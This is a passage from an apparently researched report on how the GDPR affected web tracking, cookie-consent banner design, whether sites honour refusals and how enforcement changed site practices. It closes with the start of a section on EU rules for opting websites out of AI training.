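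Counting companies on web pages also leaves out how many people they can follow and how much data they keep. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used data from a company that serves online travel sites. After the GDPR, some consumers disappeared from the company's records, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. The likely reason is that some people used to protect themselves by deleting cookies, which made each of them appear as a series of short-lived visitors. Once they could refuse tracking, they vanished from the data, and the people who remained were easier to recognise. A fall in the number of people tracked can therefore overstate the loss to the tracking company.

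Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that European firms cut the amount of data they keep in cloud storage relative to comparable American firms. The data includes all kinds of business records, such as those on staff and customers, so the study shows that the GDPR affected what firms keep but does not measure web tracking separately.

### The level in 2025 and 2026

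The figures so far describe the web as it was at least seven years ago. In January 2025, Yu and colleagues loaded the same popular international websites from servers in ten countries without responding to any cookie notices. The 420 sites that loaded properly from every country made an average of 4.8 tracker connections each when loaded from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 when loaded from the other eight countries. The US average was the highest, at 11.7. Because the sites were the same, the gap can't come from Europeans visiting different kinds of websites.

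Local sites varied much more. Popular German sites averaged 0.9 tracker connections and popular Australian ones 14.1. More than half of the German sites contacted no tracker before a click, compared with 4% of the Australian sites.

Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, found an even wider gap with a different method. They visited 743 popular websites from eight locations, ten times for each combination of location, browser and answer to the notice. In Chrome, before any click, the average site contacted 9.3 advertising and tracking domains on visits from France and 48.5 on visits from Ohio. These counts are far higher than Yu's, partly because Prasad and colleagues combined several lists of known trackers, while Yu's team used one. Because of such differences, the recent counts also cannot be compared with those from 2018 to establish a trend.

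Neither team claims to have shown that European law caused the gap, and advertising markets also differ between countries. Yu and colleagues found that visitors in Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa encountered much more tracking on the international sites than visitors in Germany and Spain did, although those four countries also require opt-in consent. They attribute this to weak enforcement. South Korea is harder to explain, because its popular local sites had about as few tracker connections as Spain's, although only 1.8% of the Korean sites showed a notice. This suggests that a low level of tracking can have causes other than asking people for consent.

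Notices became more common over the same years. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. They detected a notice on 22% of the sites in September 2018 and on 36% in September 2024. Both figures are too low, because the software detected only about half of the notices found in a manual check. In Europe, notices tend to be on the sites that track most. Yu and colleagues found that popular German sites without a notice had 55% fewer tracker connections than those with one, and Prasad and colleagues found that sites with notices accounted for most of the tracking that European visitors encountered.

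### Browser blocking and tracking without cookies

Browsers have become better at blocking trackers, which could also be mistaken for an effect of the law. In Prasad's tests, with all cookies accepted, the privacy-focused browser Brave contacted 31% fewer advertising and tracking domains than Chrome in Ohio and 13% fewer in France. If many people had moved to such browsers after 2018, studies based on real visitors might have recorded a fall that the GDPR did not cause.

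Tracker blocking is unlikely to explain much of the results above. Miller and colleagues found no significant change after the law in the number of people using Ghostery in Chrome and Firefox. They also counted a tracker if any participant encountered it during the month, so one person's blocking did not remove it if someone else's browser let it through. The recent comparisons between countries used the same browser everywhere, and Yu and colleagues switched off Firefox's built-in tracking protection, so browser blocking can't account for the gap between Germany and the US.

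The move away from third-party cookies is harder to rule out. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in third-party cookies after the GDPR and a lasting rise in first-party cookies, which belong to the site the person is visiting. Some first-party cookies can hold an identifier that the site passes to a tracking company, which raises *s*, the share of data that companies still get by another route. A study that counts only third-party cookies will therefore tend to overstate any fall in tracking.

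Yu's and Prasad's teams avoided this problem by counting contacts between the browser and known tracking companies, with or without a cookie. This count includes companies that recognise people by browser fingerprinting, if their addresses are on the researchers' list. It misses data that a website's own server sends to a tracking company after the page has loaded. It can also miss trackers that use CNAME cloaking, which makes a tracker's server address look like part of the website. Neither team measured how common these methods are. If sites use them more for European visitors, because ordinary trackers have to wait for consent there, the true gap between Europe and elsewhere is smaller than the measured one.

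### How large the effect is

The studies support two separate estimates, one for trackers that sites removed and one for trackers that sites hold back.

A reasonable central estimate for removal is a reduction of about a tenth by 2019. This lies between the 9% and 14.8% found in the two comparison-group studies and allows for the smaller effect in the wider sample. These studies capture little of the effect of refusals, because a tracker that 999 visitors refuse and one accepts still appears in that month's total. They mostly measure site owners deciding that a tracker was not worth keeping, which the formula for *R* leaves out. The GDPR therefore reduced tracking somewhat even for people who accept everything. But the reduction was too small to outweigh the growth in tracking over the same period, and nobody has shown with a comparison group that it lasted beyond 2019.

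The best evidence on whether sites hold back tracking until visitors consent comes from loading the same site in the same place with and without clicking "accept". In Prasad's French tests, accepting raised the average number of advertising and tracking domains from 9.3 to 33.9, so nearly three-quarters of them appeared only after consent. In Ohio, the average rose from 48.5 to 56.2, so only about 14% appeared only after consent. Yu and colleagues did a similar test by hand on 36 sites. Compared with accepting, ignoring the notice reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany and 21.1% in the US. Because the site and location stay the same in each test, differences between advertising markets can't explain these results. On popular sites in Europe, somewhere between half and three-quarters of tracking now starts only after the visitor accepts.

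How much visitors benefit depends on whether they accept tracking. By Prasad's figures, the average visit from France would involve about 9 advertising and tracking domains if nobody accepted, about 22 if half of visitors did, and about 34 if everyone did. Even 34 is 40% below the figure for Ohio, but visitors would have lost most of the protection that the law gives them by default.

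## What people choose and how the banner shapes it

Acceptance rates for tracking range from below 1% to almost 99%, and much of that variation comes from the design of the notice. When accepting and refusing are equally easy, most people accept (between 61% and 83% in the larger experiments). Few of them seem to feel strongly about it. In an American field experiment, requiring an extra click to accept reduced acceptances by about 70%, and requiring one to refuse reduced refusals by about as much.

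### Pre-ticked boxes

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports the first large field experiment on consent notices. Between November 2018 and March 2019, the researchers showed visitors to a German-language e-commerce site different versions of its notice and logged how 82,890 visitors responded. The site respected their choices.

Position alone strongly affected whether visitors responded to a notice. When a notice with two equal buttons sat in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar along the top. Yet 85% of the 1,000 European notices that Utz and colleagues sampled from August 2018 sat at the top or bottom, where visitors could easily ignore them.

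Pre-ticked boxes had an even stronger effect. When visitors saw a list of purposes or companies with every box already ticked, around 30% of those on mobile devices and 10% of those on computers accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1% did. Among people who submitted an answer to the list of purposes, acceptance was 83.55% with ticked boxes and 0.16% with empty ones. In both versions, most of them pressed the button without changing any boxes, so neither percentage measures how many people wanted tracking.

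The consent management platform Cookiebot gave the researchers three million logged choices from 2,000 websites. Visitors accepted 98.84% of the time when boxes were pre-ticked and 5.59% of the time when they were not. This gap was even wider than at the shop, but the websites had chosen their own settings, so the comparison was not randomised.

Wording mattered much less. Visitors responded slightly more often when the notice mentioned "cookies" instead of "your data", and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

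These results help interpret the best-known industry figure, which comes from Quantcast, another consent management platform. In July 2018 it reported that over 90% of users had consented, based on about a billion consent requests. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined Quantcast notices on 279 popular UK websites as they appeared in September 2019. Nearly a third of the notices had pre-ticked options. Only 26% met three minimum conditions: people had to take an action to consent, refusing took no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box was ticked in advance. All of the notices met the first condition, so the other 74% had pre-ticked boxes, required more clicks to refuse than to accept, or both.

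Those designs date from a year after Quantcast's announcement, and the earlier ones may have differed. Still, such notices would produce a 90% acceptance rate even among people who don't want to be tracked. If the figure counts only recorded answers, it also leaves out everyone who ignored the notice. In the German experiment on choices and nudging, between 45% and 86% of visitors did so, depending on the design and device.

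### Hiding the refuse button

Nouwens and colleagues also gave 40 participants in the United States a browser extension that added consent notices to the sites they normally visited. Each person responded to each of eight designs four times. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen, so that refusing took more clicks, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Showing more detail on the first screen lowered acceptance, by about 9 points when the notice listed the purposes of the data collection and by 20 when it listed the companies. Blocking the page did not change people's answers, although they ignored non-blocking notices nearly four times as often. About 93% of interactions never went beyond the first screen. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, so the effect sizes may differ for other people.

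*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of hidden refusal on a much larger group, run in cooperation with the French data protection authority. In 2022 the researchers sent 3,947 adults in France to three fictitious online shops that participants believed were real. The notices on the first two shops used one of six designs. The third shop showed everyone a neutral notice with identical buttons, to test whether the earlier design still affected their choice.

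| Design on the first two sites | Refused or customised on the first site | Refused or customised on the third site (neutral notice) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical accept and decline buttons | 17% | 19% |
| Decline hidden behind "customize my choices" | 4% | 10% |
| Accept button highlighted | 18% | about the same |
| Decline button highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and warning symbols | 38% | 27% |
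| "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" | 47% | 36% |

Hiding the decline button cut refusals and customised choices by about three-quarters. Highlighting the accept button had no measurable effect, perhaps because people were already used to clicking it. Half of those who accepted said they did so out of habit. The third-site results show that such a habit can form quickly, although the test covered only a few minutes.

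Earlier research on this point was inconsistent. According to Bielova and colleagues, *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) found no significant effect from hiding the decline option in a test with 228 people in the UK. The French experiment had about 657 people per design, so it could detect smaller differences and deserves more weight.

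Dimova and colleagues found that websites have since moved steadily from notices with only an accept button to notices that also let people refuse. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) examined 1,002 notices that offered a choice and found that 65% gave the options equal visual weight, while 35% emphasised acceptance. In some of these notices, the alternative to accepting was a "settings" button, which still makes refusing slower. The French results suggest that when a notice has a real refuse button, a brighter accept button affects people's choices much less than leaving out the refuse button did.

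### When both answers take one click

The best recent evidence on everyday browsing comes from Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*. They recruited 563 people in the US and replaced the consent notices in their browsers with six designs, assigned at random, first on 20 specified websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Where it could, the software passed each choice on to the website so that it took effect.

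During ordinary browsing, people shown the neutral design accepted everything 61% of the time, refused everything 14% of the time and closed the notice without answering 22% of the time. In the remaining 3% of cases, they chose which purposes to allow. On the assigned websites, where they were probably paying more attention, 65% accepted, 24% refused and only 8% closed the notice.

How much tracking is allowed depends heavily on how closing a notice is treated. American websites normally treat it as acceptance, so 83% of these visits would end in full tracking. European law treats it as refusal, which would raise *r*, the refused share, from 14% to 36% even if nobody behaved differently. People often misunderstand the American default. Among participants, 52% thought closing a notice meant refusing, and 22% thought it meant accepting. After adjusting for these beliefs, Farronato and colleagues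 estimated that 62% of choices were meant as acceptance and 30% as refusal.

Acceptance in the French experiment was higher, at 83%, but participants had to answer before continuing. Excluding closed notices, acceptance in the American results was 78%. In the German experiment, according to Bielova, 72% of those who answered a notice with identical buttons accepted. The three results are fairly close for studies in different countries.

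All three may still overstate acceptance among the general public. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) argues that participants in controlled experiments may accept because they trust the researchers to protect their data. This applies more to the French test than to the American one, where participants' answers went to real websites. But people who install a browser extension for a paid study are probably less worried about privacy than average. Lin (2026), in an updated version of *Designing Consent*, reports that a separate European sample had privacy attitudes similar to those of the American participants, but this is only partly reassuring because attitudes predicted choices poorly.

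### What people say they want

In the French survey, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data online in any way, and 52% said they were comfortable even without knowing exactly how it would be used. When the banner's buttons were identical, only 17% refused or customised, so at least 14% of participants must have accepted data sharing they said they were not comfortable with.

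Survey answers vary with the question. Only 46% of respondents were comfortable sharing their browsing history, which is much of what trackers collect. Utz and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 300 people in which about 3% were willing to accept marketing cookies, the bottom of the 3–10% range that noyb gives for people who want tracking. These low figures and the high acceptance rates can both be right, because few people want advertising cookies but many will accept them to get on with reading.

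"Accept all" also combines cookies that people value differently. Among the few Americans who chose by purpose, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and site functions, but only 7% allowed them for selecting and measuring advertisements. These people are unlikely to be typical, but their choices show that accepting all cookies doesn't necessarily mean approving of advertising trackers.

Some people accept because they misunderstand what refusing does. When Utz and colleagues asked 94 visitors what would happen if they declined, 28 expected to lose access to the site and another 12 expected their data to be collected anyway. In the American survey, 39% of those who had accepted everything said they did so because they trusted the website, and 22% cited convenience. Participants who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 percentage points more likely to refuse everything.

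People who refuse cookies seem happier with their choice. In France, 78% of those who declined were satisfied, compared with 48% of those who accepted. When Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own answers, 11 of the 40 disagreed at least somewhat that it matched their ideal settings.

About 62% of participants in both the French and American studies favoured or would use a browser tool that records their preference once. Farronato and colleagues estimate that the time spent on notices costs each person about $4 a week, assuming a notice on every new site and time worth $36 an hour. In their model, a browser-level choice saved people far more than any improvement to the banners.

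### Paying to refuse

Some websites, including many European news sites, offer no free way to refuse tracking. Their "pay or consent" notices ask visitors to accept tracking or buy a tracking-free subscription. Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera (2024), in *Paying for Privacy*, found that most visitors to such sites consented and only a few paid. The publishers' traffic did not fall after they introduced the notices.

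When refusing tracking requires a subscription, high acceptance is even weaker evidence of a preference than it is on an ordinary notice. A visitor who would refuse if it were free may accept because they don't think one article is worth a subscription or don't want to enter payment details. Acceptance shows at most that the visitor valued avoiding tracking on that site less than the price and trouble of paying.

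Regulators have not banned the model outright. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice said that users who refuse must be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in April 2024 that large platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if paying is the only alternative to tracking. A year later the Commission used the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, to fine Meta €200 million over its version.

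The position of smaller publishers is less clear, and the UK has its own rules. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* counts every accept-or-pay notice as a violation of UK law, because people must be able to refuse without disadvantage. The UK regulator's January 2025 guidance, however, allows these notices if the company can show that people consent freely.

### Design or indifference

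Two common explanations for high acceptance rates are that notices push people to accept tracking they would rather refuse, and that most people don't mind tracking enough to do anything about it.

Design doesn't fully explain why people accept tracking, since most people still accept when the buttons are equal. Habits learned from older notices could account for some of this, as the French results suggest. But most Americans also accepted, even though they see fewer consent notices than Europeans, so many people are evidently willing to put up with tracking.

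Indifference can't be the whole explanation either. Renaming the buttons to mention tracking raised refusal or customisation in France from 17% to 47%, although neither answer became harder to give. Bielova and colleagues point out that 47% is close to the combined share of people who had reservations about data sharing in the survey, but matching totals don't show that the same people refused. "Accept to be tracked" also isn't neutral wording, and participants who saw it were less likely to think that the notice was meant to serve their interests. The result still shows that many people accept without thinking about being tracked.

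In the most informative test, Farronato and colleagues made each answer harder to give in turn. The figures below come from the same participants during the same week of ordinary browsing.

| Answer | Share on the neutral notice | Share when the answer took an extra click | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 61% | about 18% | 70% |
| Reject all | 14% | about 5% | 67% |

An extra click discouraged acceptance and refusal about equally. Most people who accept or refuse on a fair notice therefore have only a slight preference for their choice. Part of the fall in acceptance may be due to confusion, since real websites almost never hide the accept button. But the German experiment supports the same conclusion, with acceptance at 72% when visitors saw two plain buttons and almost zero when they first had to tick boxes.

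Farronato's model divides the participants into 45% who mostly accept, 18% who strongly dislike sharing data, and 37% whose answer depends more on the site. Together with the 30% of choices meant as refusals and the 31% of French participants who were uncomfortable with any data sharing, this suggests that between a fifth and a third of people object to tracking. A notice with equal accept and reject buttons lets them refuse with one click. Most other people's answers will depend largely on the default and the number of clicks.

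## Whether sites honour a refusal, and what enforcement changed

Refusing on a consent notice usually reduces tracking without stopping it. In two measurements from 2019 and 2020, simulated visitors who refused everything still encountered just over 70% as much tracking as when they accepted. In 2023, about two-thirds of sites with a reject button still set analytics or advertising cookies after a visitor pressed it. Complaints and fines have probably helped put reject buttons on many more European sites, but there is much less evidence that they changed what sites do after a visitor clicks one.

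### How a refusal fails

The simplest failure is tracking visitors before they answer the consent notice. A browser runs whatever code the page contains unless the site or its consent management platform blocks it. For *Can I Opt Out Yet?* (2019), Sanchez-Rola, Dell'Amico and colleagues visited 2,000 popular websites by hand from France, Ireland and Spain in July 2018. Of the sites that tracked visitors, 92% did so before showing any notice. Only 4% of all the sites offered a clear way to refuse in the notice, and only 2.5% erased any cookies after a refusal. The researchers looked for cookie values distinctive enough to identify a person. This showed that a site was able to recognise a visitor, but not whether anyone used that ability.

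The problem was still common five years later. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) found that 73.4% of 48,843 websites with a notice set analytics or advertising cookies before the visitor had clicked anything. The two samples are too different to treat the gap between 92% and 73% as an improvement.

A second failure is that some sites record false consent in the string that the consent platform passes to advertisers. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, compared the stored string with the visitor's actual answer. Of 1,426 European sites that used IAB Europe's standard, 141 stored consent before the visitor did anything, 111 of them for every purpose in the standard. The researchers were able to refuse consent on 508 sites, but 27 of those still stored consent for every purpose. In *Not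 every cookie banner respects the user's choice*, an interview on the website of the French data protection authority (CNIL), Santos said that some platforms sent consent for hundreds of advertisers before the visitor clicked anything.

An advertising company that receives a false consent signal may follow the rules and still track someone who refused. *Say “NO” to cookies*, by the campaign group noyb, named AppNexus and PubMatic among the companies that placed tracking cookies after receiving such "fake consent". Facebook did the same, although it didn't use the industry standard.

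False records could also spread from site to site. The version of the standard that Matte's team studied, which IAB Europe has since replaced, included a cookie that all participating platforms could read and write. Twenty sites recorded consent in this shared cookie after the researchers had refused. To test whether other sites would reuse a stored answer, the team placed its own string in the browser, and 62 sites returned it as the visitor's answer.

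A correctly recorded refusal can also fail when a site sends the data with the refusal attached and relies on the recipient to discard it. Matte and colleagues' measurements may reflect this practice. The average site made 22.5 tracking requests when the visitor gave no answer and 28.8 after a refusal. False records were too rare to explain the increase, and the researchers suspect that some tracking scripts wait for the consent software to report an answer, then start even if the answer is a refusal. They couldn't see the answers that advertising companies pass directly between their servers during an auction.

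Sometimes the cookie comes from a different site. Suppose the reader in Lyon accepts tracking on a recipe site, where an advertising company stores a cookie. Later she opens a newspaper's page that loads an invisible image from the same company. The browser automatically sends the old cookie with the request for the image, so the company recognises her before she has answered the newspaper's notice. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, measured how often this happens. In July 2024 their software accepted the notices on half of a list of 20,000 popular sites, then visited the other half with the cookies it had collected. On about half of the sites that offered a way to refuse, the browser sent at least one of these cookies to a tracking company before the software had answered the notice. Clicking "refuse" made no immediate difference, but when the software reloaded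 the page, the browser no longer sent about a quarter of the cookies.

Of the 5,915 sites where the software accepted notices in that test, 90 that demanded tracking or payment set more than 35% of these cookies. Someone who refuses wherever refusing is free but accepts on a few pay-or-consent sites can therefore remain recognisable on many other sites.

The test probably overstates the problem for an ordinary person. Few people accept notices on 3,000 sites in two weeks, and the researchers extended the cookies' lifetimes so that none would expire during the test. They also turned off Firefox's Total Cookie Protection, which keeps each site's cookies separate. Safari blocks third-party cookies by default. The results apply best to people who use Chrome with its usual settings, who are the majority, since Chrome has more than 65% of the browser market.

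Browser fingerprinting works without storing a file on the device. A script draws hidden text and shapes and reads back the pixels, which vary slightly with the device's fonts, graphics hardware and software. It combines the result with details such as the time zone and screen resolution to produce an identifier that doesn't change when the user deletes cookies.

Papadogiannakis and Kourtellis looked for fingerprinting on 27,180 websites in 2020. They found it on 279 sites when their software ignored the cookie notice, 285 when it refused and 330 when it accepted. Refusing made almost no difference on the sites that used fingerprinting, but only about 1% of sites used it. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched for the function names of one widely used fingerprinting program and would have missed code that disguised them. Some sites may have been using fingerprints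 to detect fraud.

### How much tracking a refusal removes

Papadogiannakis and Kourtellis are best known for finding that more than 75% of tracking happens before visitors choose or after they refuse. That figure is based only on how many outside companies received the identifier that a site had assigned to the visitor. Their software visited each site three times, once ignoring the notice, once refusing everything and once accepting everything. On sites that shared the identifier, an average of 2.49 companies received it after a refusal and 3.04 after an acceptance. The first number is 82% of the second, which they describe as "more than 75%".

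These averages leave out sites that shared the identifier with nobody. About 65% of sites shared it after an acceptance and 56% after a refusal, so some stopped completely when the visitor refused. Across all sites, the average falls from 2.0 companies after an acceptance to 1.4 after a refusal. The table shows this average beside the tracking requests that Matte's team counted.

| Average per site | No answer | Refused | Accepted |
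|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking requests (508 sites, 2019) | 22.5 | 28.8 | 39.6 |
| Companies receiving the site's identifier (27,180 sites, 2020) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Compared with accepting, refusing reduced tracking by 27% in the first measurement and 29% in the second, while ignoring the notice reduced it by 43% and 44%. Visitors in 2019 and 2020 were therefore tracked less if they ignored a notice than if they refused. The two teams counted different things on different sites, so the close agreement makes both results more credible.

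More recent tests suggest that sites now hold back more tracking than in 2019. Leaving the notice unanswered removed almost half of the tracker connections on a small sample of sites in Germany, and nearly three-quarters of the tracking domains in a larger test in France (see the section on tracking after the GDPR). Some of the difference may come from which sites and tracker lists the tests used.

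Other researchers have counted the sites that break the rule, and their results look much worse. Bouhoula's team found analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal on 65.4% of 16,231 sites with a reject button. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) found that in October 2024, 86% of sites visited from Ireland and 85% of those visited from the UK still used at least one rejected cookie. Yet Matte's team had found that only 5% of sites recorded consent after a refusal.

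Most of this disagreement comes from what each team checked. Matte's 5% is the share of sites where the stored string was wrong, whereas Bouhoula's team looked at the cookies themselves. Among sites using IAB Europe's standard, the only kind Matte's team examined, Bouhoula's team found cookies after a refusal on 81.9%. So the software usually records the refusal correctly, but the site sets the cookies anyway. Tang's figure is higher partly because the team visited each site ten times and counted it if a rejected cookie appeared on any visit.

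These percentages also count a site that keeps a few analytics cookies after a refusal the same as one that keeps running its whole advertising operation. In Tang's comparison between countries, 85% of sites ignored refusals on visits from Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law, and 86% did on visits from Ireland. But the average site set 29 third-party cookies in Michigan and 9 in Ireland. The cookies that most often remained after a refusal were Google's analytics cookies and one from Meta. The 86% figure therefore doesn't show that refusing has almost no effect.

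Measurement error is unlikely to explain why so many sites still break the rule. Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found that about nine in ten of the ignored refusals their software had reported were real, and that the software had missed more than a third of the real ones. Differing views of the law don't explain much either. Only 16.2% of the sites that ignored a refusal relied on legitimate interest, and a joint taskforce of European regulators has said this ground can't replace consent for cookies. Bouhoula's team blames a mixture of ignorance and malice.

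### Fines, complaints and reject buttons

On 31 December 2021, the French authority fined Google and Facebook because their cookie notices had an accept button but no equally direct way to refuse. Google's fine was €150 million. Google later redesigned its notice across the EU, and Meta changed its notices outside France.

Dimova and colleagues used archived web pages to test whether other sites followed. They tracked 2,479 European sites that had a notice throughout the period. The share whose notice let visitors both accept and refuse rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The software missed many notices, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels. One member of the team works for the French authority, so the study's favourable verdict on enforcement calls for some caution.

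In France, the number of sites with a reject button jumped in the first months after the fines and again by September 2022, after Google had announced its redesign. It did not jump similarly when the authority published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. This timing is good evidence that fining two famous companies influenced other site owners more than advice did. But only 81 sites in the French sample had a notice throughout, so the jumps amount to a few dozen sites at most.

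The comparison between countries points the other way. Across 23 countries, reject buttons were more common where the regulator had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the link with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Neither number shows what caused what, since a country that cares about privacy may produce both an active regulator and careful site owners. A few countries illustrate how loose the link with cases is:

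| Country | Cookie cases | Notices with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | 61% |
| Spain | 74 | 43% |
| Slovakia | none recorded | 43% |
| France | 43 | 42% |
| Poland | 2 | 20% |

Denmark has the best result, although Dimova's team lists no fines there. France has by far the largest total in fines, at €645 million. Slovakia may have benefited from enforcement elsewhere, because many site owners and consent platforms work across borders.

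Complaints aimed at particular sites had a more direct effect. In May 2021 noyb contacted 500 websites that used the consent platform OneTrust and threatened formal complaints. By August, 42% had fixed the problems it listed. In Dimova's data, the share of OneTrust notices with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Some of the sites noyb contacted would probably have changed anyway, since reject buttons were also becoming more common elsewhere, but 42% in three months is much faster than the general trend.

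Most European sites still failed to meet minimum legal conditions years after the French fines. Nouwens, Bagge and colleagues (2025) examined the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 31 countries and found notices on 67% of them, but only 15% met those conditions, mostly because there was no reject option. Dimova's team used a different test, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but both teams found that most notices still lacked a proper way to refuse.

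### What a button achieves without inspection behind it

Reject buttons matter because they raise *r*, the share of people who refuse. Judging by the French and American experiments in the previous section, adding a button might produce 13 to 23 extra refusals per 100 people who answer. That would reduce total tracking of these people by 13% to 23% if sites honoured every refusal, but by only about 4% to 7% if each refusal removes less than 30% of the tracking, as in the 2019 and 2020 measurements.

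There is only weak evidence that sites are honouring refusals more often. Bouhoula's and Tang's teams took their measurements in 2023 and 2024, after the French fines, and found that many sites still ignored refusals. The closest thing to a repeated measurement is for sites using the consent platform Cookiebot. Bouhoula's team found that 55% of them ignored a refusal, compared with 66% in a study by Bollinger and colleagues about two years earlier. But Tang's team cites a figure of 21% from that earlier study, so even this improvement is uncertain. Tang and colleagues think violations are increasing, but the studies they compare used different definitions, and their own study visited each site ten times, which gave them more chances to find a violation.

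Regulators and courts have sometimes acted against the tracking itself, which is a more serious problem than the design of consent buttons. Yu and colleagues report that the Spanish authority fined the carmaker SEAT for setting cookies without consent and continuing after users had withdrawn it. The French authority fined Amazon €35 million, partly for processing personal data without first telling visitors. A German court ruled that sites need consent before loading Google Tag Manager, which many sites use to load other companies' tracking code. No study has measured whether other sites reduced their tracking in response to these cases.

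### Which failures inspectors can reach

The 2019 and 2020 measurements allow a rough division between ordinary rule-breaking and tracking that comes from the design of the advertising system. The average site made 28.8 tracking requests after a refusal, and would have made about 22.5 of them (78%) without any answer. The equivalent figure for the companies receiving identifiers is 80%. So about four-fifths of the tracking after a refusal came from code that didn't wait for an answer. The other fifth appeared only after the visitor had refused, and is more likely to come from advertising requests that carry the refusal.

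This division is crude. It assumes that the early requests continue after a refusal, and some of those requests may have been lawful or may themselves have relied on the recipient to discard data. Still, it suggests that inspectors can find most of the visible failures by loading a page and recording which companies the browser contacts.

It is also not technically hard for a site to comply. The recent French test shows that many commercial sites can already hold trackers back. Checking sites takes little computing power. Bouhoula's team checked about 300 websites an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, fast enough to cover its list of 97,000 in two weeks. An authority would still need staff to confirm violations and pursue the owners, which is the slow part. For example, noyb waited three years for a decision on ORF.at.

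Inspectors could save effort by starting with the consent platforms. OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google's tool together held about 62% of the market in 2024, according to Dimova's team, although some sites may use Google's tool only to deal with ad blockers. Regulators usually pursue the website owner instead, and the platforms have let owners keep notices that break the rules. The choice of platform can make a large difference. Matte's team found consent stored before any click on 37 of 50 sites using OneTrust, but on only 6 of 174 using Quantcast. Results varied among sites using the same platform, so the owners' settings must matter as well.

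It also makes sense to begin with popular sites, because they have far more visitors and fixing one protects more people. Bouhoula's team found that, among sites with a reject button, 70% of those in each country's top 1,000 ignored refusals, compared with 57% of much lower-ranked sites. Papadogiannakis and Kourtellis found the opposite pattern, with less popular sites slightly more likely to disregard choices. Their study measured how much sharing happened before users answered the consent notice, while Bouhoula's team counted any site with leftover cookies, which are more likely on a popular site with many partners.

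Site-by-site inspection works less well against tracking that is built into the advertising system. A site that sends a visitor's refusal along with the data may be following the industry standard correctly, so regulators would have to change the standard and require sites not to contact the tracking company at all. A site has less control over cookies the visitor accepted elsewhere, because it can't see which cookies another company has already stored in the browser. It can avoid the problem by not loading that company's code until the visitor agrees. Rasaii and colleagues consider this unrealistic under the current system, but they also describe a hotel website whose consent software stopped loading an Adobe tracking frame on later visits after the visitor refused.

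Browsers could prevent much of this reuse by blocking third-party cookies or keeping them separate for each site. Chrome leaves it to tracking companies to mark their own cookies for separate storage. They have little reason to do so, and only 1.3% of the tracking cookies in Rasaii's test had the mark.

Only the companies' own records would show whether they delete data they receive with a refusal, and the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand access to those records.

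## Opting websites out of AI training: the rule and who uses it

Few websites opt out of AI training, and the owners of many that do probably didn't make that decision themselves. In October 2026, between 0.70% and 3.82% of the sites on lists from five European countries had an opt-out. Platforms and hosting companies had preset most of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Popular sites and news publishers opt out much more often, so opt-outs probably cover a much larger share of the text that developers want than of websites overall.

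It is also unclear which refusals are legally valid. Under EU law, a refusal should be machine-readable, but courts disagree about what counts as machine-readable, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not published its promised list of accepted signals.

### The right to reserve

Copying a text or photograph usually requires the copyright holder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which means analysing text and data automatically to find patterns and other information. Anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company that sells AI models, may copy it for this purpose. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content on the public web.

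The five countries that Lawenda studied worded this rule differently in their national laws. In Germany, a reservation for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, and the Czech Republic and Hungary require machine-readable means. Slovak law doesn't specify a form. A sentence in a website's terms might therefore be a valid reservation in Slovakia but not in Germany, although Slovak courts must interpret their law in line with the directive.

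The copyright directive applies to whoever makes the copy, while the AI Act's duty to respect reservations, in Article 53(1)(c), applies to providers of general-purpose models. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt and two other kinds of signal. *Copyright & AI*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site run by a technology trade association, describes these as protocols adopted by standards organisations and widely used protocols that are "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions.

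Signing the Code does not protect a company from copyright claims. Lawenda points out that the Code contains a disclaimer to this effect, and that reservations of rights made by other appropriate means remain effective. A developer could follow every robots.txt file and still lose a case because a site had opted out in some other way.

### Kneschke v LAION and "machine-readable"

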